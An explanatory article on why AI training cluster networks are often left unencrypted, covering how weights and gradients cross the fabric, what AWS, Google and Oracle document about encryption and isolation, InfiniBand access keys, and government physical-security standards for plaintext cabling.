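# Why AI cluster operators leave training fabrics unencrypted

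## What a training fabric carries and what encrypting it would mean

Companies train large AI models on clusters of accelerators, chips such as GPUs that do the arithmetic of a neural network in parallel. A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, and one chip would need years to train it, so engineers spread the job over hundreds or thousands of them. The chips must exchange results throughout every training step. The training fabric is the back-end network that carries this traffic between servers. Depending on how the engineers divide the model, the traffic may be gradients (the corrections that training applies to the model), activations (intermediate results of running the training text through the model) or weights. The weights are the learned numbers that make up the model, so anyone who copies them has the model.

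Many operators send all of this in plaintext, readable to anyone who can tap a cable or take over a switch, and they have published little about why. The reasons that come up are that the building is already locked, encryption would reduce speed, network hardware cannot encrypt fast enough, switches do arithmetic on the data in transit, and encrypted traffic is harder to debug. The research organisation RAND defines five security levels for protecting model weights, SL1 to SL5, each aimed at a more capable class of attacker. It ranks attackers by operational capacity, from amateurs (OC1) to the top-priority operations of the most capable states (OC5).

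### The three networks of a cluster

Oracle, which rents GPU clusters to customers, distinguishes three networks in each cluster. The front-end network connects the servers to storage, to other cloud services and sometimes to the internet. The training fabric connects the servers to one another for the training job. The scale-up interconnect joins accelerators within one server or across a few neighbouring servers, using technologies such as NVIDIA's NVLink. It lets one chip load from and store to another's memory.

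Cisco (2025), a maker of network switches, lists storage and management as separate networks. Training software regularly saves the weights to disk as checkpoints, which travel over the front-end or storage network, so encrypting the training fabric would not protect them.

A typical server holds eight GPUs. In Cisco's larger designs, each GPU has its own port on the fabric, commonly at 400 gigabits per second (Gb/s). Port 1 of every server connects to the first leaf switch, port 2 to the second, and so on up to eight. Each leaf switch and the ports connected to it form a rail. Spine switches connect the leaf switches, but traffic between two GPUs on the same rail can pass through a single leaf switch without reaching a spine. Cisco's worked design connects 512 GPUs in 64 servers this way, with eight leaf switches and four spines.

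### From one accelerator's memory to another's

On an ordinary network, the operating system handles every message, using the processor to copy the data, wrap it and pass it to the network interface card (NIC). Training fabrics avoid this through remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which the NIC writes straight into another machine's memory without involving its processor. An extension, GPUDirect RDMA, lets the NIC access accelerator memory as well. Gershon, Seelam and colleagues (2024), in *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development*, compared this direct path with ordinary TCP networking on an IBM cluster of 1,024 GPUs. For messages of 500 MB and more, TCP levelled off at around 6 GB/s, while the direct path reached between 20 and 30 GB/s. With TCP, the data crossed the link between processor and NIC twice, once coming from the GPU and once going to the NIC. That hardware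 is now old, but the data still takes the same route.

In most large clusters, RDMA runs over InfiniBand, which has its own switches and adapters, or RoCE, which sends RDMA packets over Ethernet.

Two accelerators, A and B, sit in different servers. Each holds a copy of the same model and has computed a gradient from its own share of the training text, and they need the sum of the two gradients. A's gradient starts in A's memory. A communication library (NVIDIA's is NCCL) cuts it into chunks and tells A's NIC to send one. The NIC reads the chunk from A's memory across PCIe, the server's internal bus, and divides it into packets. On a RoCE network, it wraps each payload in UDP, IP and Ethernet headers. The leaf switch reads the headers and forwards the packet, through a spine switch if B is connected to a different leaf. B's NIC strips the headers and writes the payload into B's memory. *fabric-lib*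 (Licker, Hu and colleagues, 2025) explains that this kind of write needs no action from the receiving side at the time, because the sender supplies a memory address and a key that the receiver handed out beforehand. B then adds A's chunk to its own.

No CPU touches the payload anywhere on that route. Software on the host encrypts web traffic, but encrypting gradients that way would send them through the host CPU, which RDMA is designed to bypass. Encryption on a training fabric therefore has to happen in the NIC, the switch port or the accelerator.

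An exchange among more than two accelerators is a collective operation, in which they combine or share data. *Distributed Hybrid Parallelism for Large Language Models* (2026) defines the common ones. In a reduce-scatter, the group sums its data and each member keeps one slice of the total. In an all-gather, each member starts with one slice and ends with all of them. An all-reduce gives every member the full sum, and a reduce-scatter followed by an all-gather has the same effect. In an all-to-all, each member sends a different piece of data to every other member.

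*The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) calculates the traffic for a ring, the usual way of running an all-reduce on large data. Each of *p* accelerators passes chunks to its neighbour, first to accumulate partial sums and then to circulate the finished ones. For a gradient of *M* bytes, each accelerator sends 2 × (*p* − 1)/*p* × *M* bytes. With eight accelerators and a 256 MB gradient, each sends 448 MB.

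### What each way of splitting the model puts on the fabric

In plain data parallelism, every accelerator holds the whole model and works on different text. Only gradients cross the fabric, once per update, and the gradient has one entry per model parameter. The 256 MB above is the gradient size for a small model with 128 million parameters, at two bytes per entry.

Keeping a full copy of the optimizer's working data on every accelerator wastes memory, so engineers often divide it among them. NVIDIA's *Megatron Core User Guide*, the documentation for a widely used training library, gives an example with 16 parameters and four accelerators. A reduce-scatter leaves each accelerator with four finished gradient entries. Each accelerator updates the four parameters it owns at 32-bit precision and converts the results to 16-bit. An all-gather then gives all four accelerators all 16 new parameters.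 NVIDIA's *Layer-wise distributed optimizer* explains that every GPU needs the updated model for its next pass. So a run that looks like ordinary data parallelism, with a full copy of the model on each chip, can send a complete new set of weights over the fabric at every step.

Sharded data parallelism goes further and divides the parameters too. The two common versions are ZeRO-3, from the DeepSpeed library, and PyTorch's FSDP. Each accelerator permanently stores only its own shard. It gathers a layer's other shards from its peers before computing that layer and discards them afterwards, once in the forward pass and again in the backward pass. *FCDP* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the traffic into each server as (*n* − 1)/*n* × *W* for each full gather of the weights, where *n* is the number of servers and *W* is the size of the weights. Two gathers and one reduce-scatter of gradients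 come to roughly 3*W* per step.

Some organisations train production models this way. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes training on 2,048 NVIDIA B300 GPUs, with the parameters sharded over groups of 128. If a server holds eight GPUs, each group spans sixteen servers, so the parameter gathers have to cross between servers.

Other schemes leave the weights in place and move activations. In pipeline parallelism, each accelerator or group of accelerators holds a run of consecutive layers and sends its output to the next. For their small model, Avesani and colleagues count about 50 MB of activations crossing each boundary in the forward pass and the same amount of activation gradients returning in the backward pass. Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token (a word or part of a word) to a few of many sub-networks, called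 experts. The tokens' activations travel to the experts and back, which takes two all-to-all exchanges per layer in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. With eight accelerators and one expert per token, each accelerator sends close to 44 MB per exchange. Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic inside a single layer and needs four all-reduces per layer per step. Such frequent traffic suits only the fastest links, so engineers usually keep it on the scale-up interconnect.

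Real training runs combine several of these schemes. AMD's *NCCL/RCCL collective operations guide* lists the operations that each scheme uses in Megatron-LM, another widely used training program, where a single job may use all the schemes. The job's traffic is the sum of the traffic from each scheme, and each keeps its own timing.

### A trillion parameters

A model with one trillion parameters, at two bytes each, has 2 terabytes (TB) of weights. Suppose an operator trains it on 128 servers with eight GPUs each, sharding the parameters across all 1,024 GPUs. Each GPU stores just under 2 GB of weights, and each server stores about 16 GB.

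For one all-gather of the full model, a server must bring in everything it does not already hold:

(127/128) × 2 TB ≈ 1.98 TB

Eight 400 Gb/s links together deliver 400 GB/s, so this takes about 5 seconds. *The Endgame of FSDP Communication* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 47.5 GB/s of useful data per 400 Gb/s rail instead of the nominal 50 GB/s, which raises the time to 5.2 seconds.

In the same work's design, GPU number *l* in each server exchanges shards only with GPU number *l* in the other servers, over rail *l*. The scale-up interconnect then copies what arrives to the other seven GPUs in the server. Each cable therefore delivers 127 shards of just under 2 GB, about 248 GB in all, or an eighth of the model.

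These figures assume that every server needs every parameter, each byte enters a server only once, the load spreads evenly over the eight rails, and nothing else competes for the links. The 5 seconds are the total for all layers, which the software gathers one at a time, overlapping the transfers with computation. Over a whole step, the two gathers and the gradient exchange bring about 6 TB into each server, if the gradients also take two bytes per parameter.

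Because each GPU keeps the same shard from step to step, a tap on one cable only ever collects newer versions of the same eighth of the model. A leaf switch in Cisco's rail layout carries that same eighth from many servers. An eavesdropper would need traffic from all eight rails to assemble the model. Operators should not count on this protection, which is an accident of the layout. If the library instead ran one large ring that entered each server through a single NIC, nearly the whole model would pass over each cable in the ring.

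### Keeping weights off the fabric

Some layouts send no weights between servers during training. Park and colleagues describe one from an earlier system, MiCS, which shards the parameters only among the GPUs within each server. Each server therefore holds a complete copy, and its GPUs gather parameters over its internal links. (The paper's traffic table lists as much between-server gathering for MiCS as for full sharding, which does not fit that description.) Gradients still travel between servers, because every server has to apply the same update.

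Keeping a full copy of the weights on each server takes more memory. For a model of 30 billion parameters on four servers, the weights take up 7.5 GB per GPU instead of 1.9 GB. Each server must also keep all of the optimizer's data, or the updated weights will cross the fabric after every step, as in the toy case of 16 parameters. NVIDIA's *Distributed Optimizer* gives a total of 18 bytes per parameter for 16-bit weights with 32-bit gradients. For 30 billion parameters, that is 540 GB per server, or 67.5 GB per GPU before any activations, which is tight but possible on current chips. For a trillion parameters, it is 18 TB per server, which no eight-GPU machine can hold.

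Pipeline parallelism avoids that limit by splitting the trillion-parameter model into 64 stages of consecutive layers. Each stage fits on one server, which divides it among its GPUs with tensor parallelism. A server then holds 15.6 billion parameters, which need 281 GB at 18 bytes per parameter, or 35 GB per GPU. Several servers hold copies of each stage, sum their gradients with an all-reduce and apply the same update independently. Activations and gradients cross the fabric, but weights do not. This arrangement duplicates optimizer data in every copy and leaves servers idle while stages wait for one another.

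Even then, the traffic would be worth stealing. Someone who had an old checkpoint, knew the optimizer's settings and had recorded every summed gradient since that checkpoint could in principle repeat the updates and reconstruct the current weights.

The separation also breaks down once reinforcement learning begins. In this later phase of training, one group of accelerators (the trainer) updates the model while another (the inference workers) uses it to produce answers for scoring. The inference workers need the new weights after each update or every few updates. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two pools of GPUs on a shared high-bandwidth interconnect. The trainer's GPUs send the updated weights by RDMA to every inference GPU, and each inference replica holds the full model. Licker and colleagues, at the search company Perplexity, moved a trillion-parameter model from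 256 training GPUs to 128 inference GPUs in 1.3 seconds. *LlamaRL* (2025) reports moving several terabytes in about 2 seconds.

These transfers are the most direct exposure because they carry the whole model in a form that is ready to run. They don't always have to be full copies, though. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) presents a method that sends only the weights that have changed, which shrinks each update by a factor of 32 to 54, or up to about 100 with compression. A thief who recorded one of these updates would still need an earlier full copy of the model to apply it to. The inference workers need that copy too, and if they receive it over the fabric, a thief could record it at the start of the run.

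### What encryption would add

The word "encryption" covers three separate protections. Confidentiality means nobody without the key can read the data. Integrity means the receiver can detect any change made in transit. Authentication means the receiver can tell who sent the data. A cipher alone provides only confidentiality, so modern network standards also attach a cryptographic tag to each packet, which the receiver can check only with the right key.

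Ordinary fabric traffic has features that resemble these protections but are much weaker. Ethernet frames carry a checksum to catch accidental bit flips, but anyone who alters a frame on purpose can compute a new one. The memory key for an RDMA write travels inside the packet, so anyone who can read the fabric's traffic can read the key. InfiniBand's partition keys are membership labels that switches and NICs check to isolate customers from each other, but they don't encrypt the traffic. Avesani and colleagues point out that standard packet-inspection tools can often capture traffic on RoCE networks. NVLink and PCIe traffic is much harder to observe without special hardware.

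An operator who wants to encrypt has to decide where the cipher starts and stops. Link encryption protects the hop between two adjacent devices. The NIC encrypts, the leaf switch decrypts, reads the packet and encrypts it again for the next cable, and every later switch does the same. MACsec is the standard for this on Ethernet. End-to-end encryption runs between the sending and receiving endpoints, and the switches forward a payload they cannot read. The endpoint can be the NIC or the accelerator itself, and the choice determines whether the server's internal bus carries plaintext. On the route from A to B, the payload is readable at these points:

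| Point on the path | No encryption | Link encryption | End-to-end, NIC to NIC | End-to-end, accelerator to accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's memory | plaintext | plaintext | plaintext | plaintext |
| PCIe bus to A's NIC | plaintext | plaintext | plaintext | encrypted |
| Every cable on the way | plaintext | encrypted | encrypted | encrypted |
| Inside each leaf or spine switch | plaintext | plaintext | encrypted | encrypted |
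| PCIe bus from B's NIC | plaintext | plaintext | plaintext | encrypted |
| B's memory | plaintext | plaintext | plaintext | plaintext |

Link encryption therefore stops someone who taps a cable from reading the traffic, but someone who controls a switch can still read everything that passes through it. A compromisedswitch could also change a gradient, encrypt the result correctly and send it on, because under link encryption B's NIC can verify only that a packet came from the switch next to it. With end-to-end encryption, the altered packet would fail its integrity check at B.

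In every column of the table, the accelerators' memory is unencrypted. An attacker who controls the server may therefore be able to read the weights there, even if the network traffic is encrypted. Confidential computing, a separate set of hardware features, protects data while a chip processes it by shielding memory from the host system.

End-to-end encryption would leave packet headers readable, because switches need them to forward packets. An observer inside a switch could still see which NICs exchange traffic, how much they send and when. Training traffic is unusually regular, with large bursts that repeat at every step, and the size of the gradient exchange alone would give a fair estimate of the model's parameter count.

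## What operators use in place of encryption

There is no public count of how many training fabrics are unencrypted. The evidence comes from cloud providers' documentation, engineers who work on network security, and NVIDIA, the main maker of InfiniBand hardware. Amazon Web Services (AWS) encrypts its fabric. Google encrypts one of its two RDMA networks but doesn't make clear whether it encrypts the other, which its GPU machines use. Oracle has described its fabrics' defences at length without mentioning packet encryption.

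None of the three gives a reason in this documentation for leaving a fabric unencrypted. Inavolu and Hasan (2026), two engineers who don't speak for an operator, give the most direct explanation in *MACsec-Protected RDMA on DPUs*. The usual encryption tools, such as TLS for web traffic and IPsec for network packets, run in software on the host, which RDMA bypasses. In their example, one server processes a user's prompt and sends the intermediate results to a second server, which writes the answer. Those results cross the fabric unencrypted, exposed to a cable tap, a rogue switch or another customer on the same network. Gradients and activations travel the same way during training. They were presenting a method of encrypting RDMA, so they had an interest in stressing the problem, but the technical point is sound.

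An operator could bring the usual tools back by giving up RDMA, but the network can then be much slower. NVIDIA's *EFA (RDMA over AWS Fabric) on EKS* compares RDMA with ordinary TCP for the same kind of hand-off between servers, using a small language model and a long prompt. The first word of the answer took about 1 second to appear with RDMA and about 98 seconds with TCP.

A fabric is therefore unencrypted unless the operator sets up encryption. This default doesn't explain why an operator would leave the fabric unencrypted once the hardware can encrypt.

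### AWS

AWS uses the Elastic Fabric Adapter (EFA), a network interface it designed itself, for its training fabric. EFA is the only RDMA fabric on AWS, which offers neither InfiniBand nor RoCE. In *Data protection*, part of its guidance for high-performance computing, AWS says it automatically encrypts EFA traffic between cluster members "with no impact to performance", but it gives no measurements to support that claim. The encryption runs on Nitro, AWS's custom hardware, which handles networking in place of the server's main processor. The traffic is encrypted with a 256-bit authenticated cipher, which provides integrity as well as confidentiality.

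AWS describes this as encryption between instances, its term for rented servers. That suggests the data is encrypted end to end from NIC to NIC, which would leave it in plaintext on each server's internal bus.

AWS's *Data protection in Amazon EC2* lists the machine types that have this protection, including the NVIDIA GPU machines from P4d to P6e-GB200 and the Trn1 and Trn2 families, which use Amazon's Trainium chips. The two communicating servers must also be in the same AWS region and in the same private network or two directly linked ones, and their traffic must not pass through a device such as a load balancer. An ordinary training cluster meets these conditions.

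Amazon has also presented EFA encryption as a way to keep unauthorised people away from model weights. In Amazon's *AWS and NVIDIA Extend Collaboration to Advance Generative AI Innovation* (2024), the two companies announced that EFA would encrypt data between servers during distributed training, and that NVIDIA's GB200 would allow encryption of the NVLink connections between GPUs. The announcement also mentions independent verification by NCC Group, a security firm, but this may not cover EFA encryption because it follows a sentence about how Nitro protects data during processing.

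At least one large operator, Amazon, regards traffic inside the cluster as worth protecting. It lists protected communication between accelerator devices as one of three principles for secure AI infrastructure. The other two are keeping customers' AI data from the operator and letting customers keep it from their own users.

AI laboratories have published little about their own fabrics. A laboratory that rents the listed machines from AWS gets an encrypted fabric by default. If it moved the same training run to another provider, it might lose that encryption even if its software stayed the same.

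### Google

According to an older Google Cloud account of its virtual network, Google's general policy was to encrypt all traffic that left the physical boundaries it controlled. By 2022, the company had gradually extended encryption to almost all data in transit (Vahdat and Hassas Yeganeh, *Announcing PSP's cryptographic hardware offload at scale is now open source*). PSP is a Google protocol that lets the NIC encrypt traffic.

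As of April 2025, Google Cloud's *Encryption in transit* promises encryption of customer data within Google's networks "unless described otherwise in this section". For traffic between virtual machines, each pair of host computers sets up a session key and replaces it periodically. The document excludes NVLink, which connects GPUs, and ICI, which connects TPUs, Google's own accelerators. NVLink is a scale-up interconnect, but ICI can join thousands of TPUs across many servers, so in a TPU cluster it carries much of the traffic that a GPU cluster would send over the training fabric. Google's promise doesn't cover that traffic, though the exclusion alone doesn't prove that ICI traffic is unencrypted.

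Google offers two kinds of RDMA network, and Google Cloud's *RDMA network profiles* lists which machine types use each. H4D and Z4M machines use Falcon, a transport protocol that Google developed. Google Cloud describes Falcon connections as encrypted with PSP. Neither machine type belongs to the A series, Google's main line of GPU machines for AI. The newer A-series machines use RoCE. These are the A3 Ultra, A4 and A4X virtual machines and the A4X Max and A5X bare-metal machines, which customers rent as whole physical servers.

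Google's list of RoCE features does not mention encryption, and its encryption document does not mention RDMA. Google classes its RoCE networks as virtual private cloud (VPC) networks and promises to encrypt connections between virtual machines in VPC networks. Taken literally, this promise covers A3 Ultra, A4 and A4X but not the bare-metal machines. But RoCE traffic uses separate NICs that the ordinary virtual network cannot use, and Google describes encryption for Falcon but not for RoCE. The RoCE traffic therefore seems more likely to be unencrypted, but Google has not confirmed this.

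According to its RoCE documentation, Google Cloud connects the eight RDMA NICs in each A3 Ultra or A4 server to what it calls an isolated RDMA network. These NICs cannot have external addresses, so they have no route to the internet, and customers cannot connect the network to a VPN or another network. Inside the network, the default firewall rules allow all incoming and outgoing traffic. Customers can add a limited set of rules for virtual machines but none for bare-metal servers. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* comes closest to giving a reason for trusting such a network, with a general remark that Google relies on physical data center security to help protect its systems.

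| Network | Machine types | What the operator has published about encryption |
|---|---|---|
| AWS, EFA | P4d to P6e-GB200, Trn1, Trn2 and others | Nitro hardware encrypts automatically |
| Google, Falcon | H4D, Z4M | PSP encrypts connections |
| Google, RoCE | A3 Ultra, A4, A4X, A4X Max, A5X | Nothing specific to RoCE |
| Google, ICI | TPUs | Outside the scope of its encryption promise |
| Oracle, RoCE | Earlier GPU clusters | Describes isolation only |
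| Oracle, InfiniBand | GB200 | Describes isolation only |

### Oracle's RoCE clusters

In 2026, Oracle published the fullest account of a training fabric's defences. It rents out bare-metal servers on which the customer has root access (full administrative control). A hostile customer, or someone who has broken into a customer's account, can therefore make the server's NIC do anything its firmware allows. Either could also switch off security software on the server, so Oracle puts its controls in the network and in parts of the NIC that the customer can't change.

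Oracle's first large clusters used RoCE, and Oracle controls admission to them with 802.1X, a standard way of making a device prove its identity to a switch. A newly connected server cannot reach the training fabric until it authenticates. Its switch port then takes on the settings for the cluster to which Oracle's control system has assigned the server, and from then on the switches enforce the boundary between customers. The authentication system runs on a separate network that machines on the fabric cannot reach.

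Oracle uses 802.1X to decide whether a server may join a cluster and, if so, which one. The check does not encrypt the packets that the server sends afterwards.

### Oracle's InfiniBand clusters

Oracle added InfiniBand when it began renting out NVIDIA's GB200 systems. InfiniBand comes from supercomputing, where a single organisation runs each machine and trusts the people who use it, though there may be many of them. A controller called the subnet manager discovers the devices on the network, gives them addresses and writes the forwarding and access tables into switches and NICs, all over the same fabric that carries customers' data. InfiniBand has no equivalent of 802.1X admission, because the subnet manager has to communicate with each NIC over the fabric to configure it. A customer with root access is therefore connected to the network's controller from the start.

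Oracle found little public guidance on securing InfiniBand against such customers. It worked with its hardware vendor and joined the industry association that publishes the specifications.

The main boundary is the partition, a group of devices that may exchange packets. Oracle's control system creates one for each customer cluster, adds the NICs of every server it assigns to that cluster, and removes them when the customer gives up the server. Every device must also belong to a default partition so that the subnet manager can reach it. In InfiniBand, a partition's members are either full or limited, and two limited members cannot exchange packets. Oracle makes customers' NICs limited members of the default partition, so they can use it to reach the subnet manager but not one another.

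Both the NIC and the switch enforce these rules. The NIC accepts only firmware with a valid signature, which stops a customer from installing a version that skips the check. The switch next to the NIC checks packets as they arrive from the server and again as they leave a port. It reports dropped packets to the subnet manager, and Oracle investigates the alerts.

Partition membership depends on a 64-bit hardware identifier, the GUID, which someone with root access can change. NVIDIA's InfiniBand security guidelines first describe GUIDs as hardware-maintained values that help restrict impersonation, but later warn that an untrusted NIC could report a false one. Someone who forges a GUID might get into another customer's partition. Even if the subnet manager noticed the duplicate, it would cut off both NICs, including the innocent customer's.

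Oracle uses a fixed topology file. At the factory, its rack builders record the GUID of every switch and NIC. The control system uses these records to generate the file, which lists the device that should be connected to each switch port. When the subnet manager finds a GUID on the wrong port, it disables only that port, so the real owner of the GUID stays connected.

The subnet manager configures devices with subnet management packets, which NVIDIA exempts from partition checks. If customers could forge these packets, they might be able to rewrite the partition tables. Each device therefore holds a 64-bit management key (M_Key) and ignores any command to change its settings unless it includes the right key. According to Oracle, most InfiniBand installations use a single key for the whole network. Oracle gives every switch and NIC a different key and changes the keys daily.

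The M_Key can stop protecting a device when the subnet manager is absent. InfiniBand lets an operator set a lease period, which starts when a device receives a wrong key and reports it. If no subnet manager responds before the period ends, the device drops its protection so that a replacement manager can take over. An operator can make the lease infinite, but this makes recovery harder. Oracle does not state its lease setting, but it raises the problem of an absent subnet manager and adds a second barrier for that case. Firmware on each customer's NIC blocks subnet management packets from the server. Oracle locks this setting with a private key before handing the server over, so root access is not enough to undo it.

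Customers can still send other management requests, such as queries about routes. Oracle limits how many each server can send so that one customer can't overwhelm the subnet manager, and it requires another key for sensitive queries. A further key stops an impostor from taking over as subnet manager during a handover.

All of these measures defend against a hostile customer with root access to a server. Oracle doesn't explicitly say that its customers' traffic is unencrypted. But it wrote the account to show customers how thoroughly it protects the fabric, so it is unlikely to have left out encryption if it used any.

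### Access tokens

NVIDIA states that InfiniBand keys serve as access tokens and take no part in cryptographic operations, such as encrypting data or proving that nobody has altered it. A device compares the key in a packet with a number it has stored, and accepts or drops the packet depending on the result.

| Key | Where it travels | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| M_Key (management) | In subnet management packets | Who may configure a switch or NIC |
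| P_Key (partition) | In the header of each data packet | Which devices may exchange packets |
| Q_Key (queue) | In packets sent without a fixed connection | Which senders a receiving queue accepts |
| R_Key (remote memory) | In requests to read or write another machine's memory | Which memory a remote machine may use |
| L_Key (local memory) | Not sent | Which memory an application may use on its own server |

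NVIDIA has further keys for special functions, including arithmetic inside switches, and they work on the same principle.

The R_Key is the memory key that a receiver hands out before an RDMA write. NVIDIA builds the key check into the NIC's silicon, so even an attacker with root access to the server cannot turn it off. The check can stop a machine in the right partition from writing to memory it has not been given access to, but it does not hide the data in a permitted write.

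### What a partition check does to a packet

Take accelerators A and B again, this time in two servers that one customer rents on an InfiniBand fabric. The customer's partition has the number 0x0012 in hexadecimal. A P_Key has 16 bits: the lower 15 hold the partition number, and the top bit is 1 for a full member and 0 for a limited member. Both servers are full members, so their P_Key is 0x8012. A now sends B a piece of a gradient:

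1. A's NIC takes the P_Key from its partition table and writes it into the packet's transport header. Software on the server can choose an entry in the table but cannot supply a number of its own.
2. The leaf switch reads the P_Key and looks for a match among the entries that the subnet manager has set for A's port. The lower 15 bits must be the same, and at least one of the two top bits must be 1. Both conditions hold, so the switch forwards the packet.
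3. The switch port facing B makes the same comparison before it lets the packet out.
4. B's NIC compares the P_Key with its own table, removes the headers and writes the gradient into B's memory.

If another customer's server, C, belongs to partition 0x0034 and sends B a packet marked 0x8012, the switch next to C finds no entry for 0x0012 on C's port. It drops the packet and notifies the subnet manager. A P_Key doesn't have to be secret, because the switch checks what C's port is allowed to send, and using the right number doesn't get the packet through.

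In the default partition, customers' NICs hold 0x7FFF and the subnet manager holds 0xFFFF. The lower 15 bits always match, so the top bit determines whether the check succeeds. It fails between two customers' NICs, because both have a top bit of 0, but succeeds between a customer's NIC and the subnet manager, whose top bit is 1.

None of these steps changes the gradient, so it crosses every cable from A to B as readable numbers. The P_Key is a label in the packet header, and devices use it only to decide whether a packet continues.

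This system does not stop someone who taps A's cable. The tap copies the signal as it passes, without checking a partition table or discarding packets that belong to someone else, so the eavesdropper gets both the gradient and the P_Key in front of it. The switch still accepts the original packet, and nothing indicates to the switch that a copy exists.

RoCE packets are just as readable. Inavolu and Hasan show that one of the packet headers contains the memory address, the R_Key and the length of the transfer, so an eavesdropper would learn both the data and where in B's memory it was going.

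The M_Key, Q_Key and R_Key depend on secrecy, yet they cross the fabric in readable packets. Oracle changes its management keys daily, which limits how long a copied key stays useful, but an eavesdropper who is still listening can copy the next one. To use these keys to send packets, the eavesdropper would also need a way to inject packets into the fabric.

### Separate customers, readable traffic

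Oracle's design lets customers with complete control of their servers share a fabric, but prevents them from sending packets into one another's clusters or reconfiguring the network. Ordinary link encryption would not prevent either. Without partitions, hostile customers could still flood another customer's NICs with traffic, and without management keys, they could try to reprogram the switches. An operator that encrypts its fabric therefore still needs isolation, and AWS combines the two by encrypting traffic within a customer's private network.

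Isolation does not keep data confidential from someone who can read a cable or control a switch, because it relies on switches following the subnet manager's tables and on cables delivering packets only to the devices at their ends.

Isolation also provides less protection to a laboratory that has a whole cluster to itself. The laboratory has no other customers to keep out, and the servers in a training job normally share a partition because they must exchange data. If an intruder takes over one server, that server's packets carry a valid P_Key and pass every partition check on the way to the others.

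## The argument from physical security of the data hall

The simplest argument for leaving a training fabric unencrypted is that no eavesdropper can get near it. The cables and switches are all inside a guarded building, nobody can reach them without permission, and everyone with permission is trustworthy. If all of that is true, encryption adds little.

Operators rarely spell this out, beyond Google's general remark about relying on physical data center security.

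The argument is strongest for a company that owns its building, employs the guards and keeps each training job in one hall. An intruder who reaches a cable there can also reach the servers, and could attack those even if the cable were encrypted. Better doors and guards would protect the cables, servers and disks, so a company with a limited security budget could reasonably spend it on the building first.

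### Classified data in plaintext

The US government accepts a version of this argument for its own secrets. A Defense Department checklist, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *Classified Transmission* (2026), requires approved encryption or physical protection for classified traffic outside "an area approved for unprotected transmission". The traffic can travel in plaintext inside such an area.

The physical alternative to encryption is a protected distribution system (PDS), which is ordinary cable inside a pipe or other carrier that makes tampering difficult and visible. *Protected Distribution Systems (PDS)* (2015), from the Committee on National Security Systems, requires both ends to be in a controlled access area, where staff escort outsiders or keep them under continuous surveillance.

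The protection between the two ends depends on the data, the surroundings and the local threat. If Top Secret data crosses an area with controls suited only to Confidential material, a metal or plastic pipe or an armoured cable is enough in a low-threat location. In a medium-threat location, CNSS requires something stronger, such as steel conduit with permanently sealed joints, mounted 2.5 cm from the wall so that an inspector can see every side.

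CNSS puts detecting an intrusion ahead of preventing one. For Top Secret data, someone normally has to inspect the route at random times, twice a day or four times a day in a medium-threat area. Alarms can replace these inspections if guards can respond within 15 minutes.

The Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS) tells US agencies to consider encryption before they build a protected distribution system (PDS), which is physically secured cabling for unencrypted data. It advises against using a PDS in high-threat locations and requires encryption wherever access is uncontrolled. A training fabric inside one well-guarded hall resembles the places where the government allows plaintext, but the government requires stronger physical protection for more valuable data, and an official must accept the risk of any exception in writing.

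NIST, the US standards agency, takes a similar position in SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls. Control SC-8 covers data in transit, which NIST says organisations can protect "by physical or logical means", such as PDS or encryption. In the previous edition, the enhancement SC-8(1) required cryptography unless other physical safeguards protected the data, wording preserved in Cloudaware's *SC-8 (1) Cryptographic or Alternate Physical Protection*. NIST has since dropped that exception and made PDS a separate enhancement, SC-8(5). An organisation can still choose physical protection under SC-8, but it must encrypt if it has adopted SC-8(1).

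FedRAMP approves cloud services for US government use. Its guidance, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *SC-8 Transmission Confidentiality and Integrity*, let providers protect each data flow, including traffic between servers, with encryption, physical protection or both. Data inside a controlled access area counted as physically protected if the provider adopted seven NIST controls. A well-run commercial data hall could meet these controls, which include two forms of identification at the door, round-the-clock guards, video surveillance and checks for equipment leaving the building.

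Even then, according to myctrl.tools, FedRAMP "strongly encouraged" encryption. FedRAMP's 2026 listing, *System and Communications Protection (SC)*, includes cryptographic protection in all three baselines and protected distribution systems in none, and it gives no guidance on physical alternatives. FedRAMP's rules don't bind a laboratory that trains its own model, but they suggest that the government is becoming less willing to accept physical security in place of encryption.

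### Fabrics that span several buildings

A training fabric can extend beyond one data hall. *ACOS* (2026), a design for training networks built from cheap optical switches, cites commercial 800 Gb/s optical modules with ranges of 100 m, 500 m and 2 km. The longest range is enough to connect buildings on a campus.

If an operator shards the trillion-parameter model from earlier across 128 servers and puts 64 of them in each of two buildings, each building stores half of the weights, or 1 TB. Twice per training step, an all-gather requires each building to send its half to the other, so the complete model crosses between them. Engineers could avoid this by keeping a full set of shards in each building. Mainly gradients would then cross, but those are worth stealing too.

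CNSS has detailed rules for cables that carry plaintext between buildings. The usual method is to bury the carrier at least 1 m deep, on land that the government or its contractor owns or leases. In a medium-threat location, the carrier also needs about 20 cm of concrete around it or an equivalent steel and concrete container. Manholes need locks or alarms, and inspectors check the ground for 5 m on either side of the route. Plaintext fibre in an ordinary campus duct would fall well short of these rules. For connections between separate sites, CNSS prefers encryption.

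A draft standard for AI companies is stricter still. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that is working out how to reach RAND's highest security level and whose contributors include security staff from AI laboratories. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) requires every system with direct access to the most sensitive weights to be in a "weight enclave", which must fit within one facility. It forbids direct network connections between enclaves, so large transfers must go on encrypted disks or other physical media. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues acknowledge that this could make training across several sites infeasible.

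An operator with less demanding requirements could leave traffic within each hall unencrypted and encrypt only the links between buildings. Google's older policy of encrypting traffic that left its physical boundaries followed the same principle.

### Rented halls

Many AI companies rent space in someone else's data center or rent the whole cluster from a cloud provider. In either case, the model's owner depends on guards who work for another company. The landlord may also rent neighboring space to other tenants, whose staff and contractors also need to enter the building.

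CNSS tells agencies to consider several conditions when they assess the risk to a protected distribution system (PDS), including unaffiliated tenants in the same facility, dependence on contract guards, and nearby infrastructure that needs maintenance. NIST warns that customers of standard commercial transmission services may struggle to obtain assurances about security, and suggests compensating controls where they can't. Encryption is an obvious one, because it protects the data on the cable even if the landlord's guards make a mistake.

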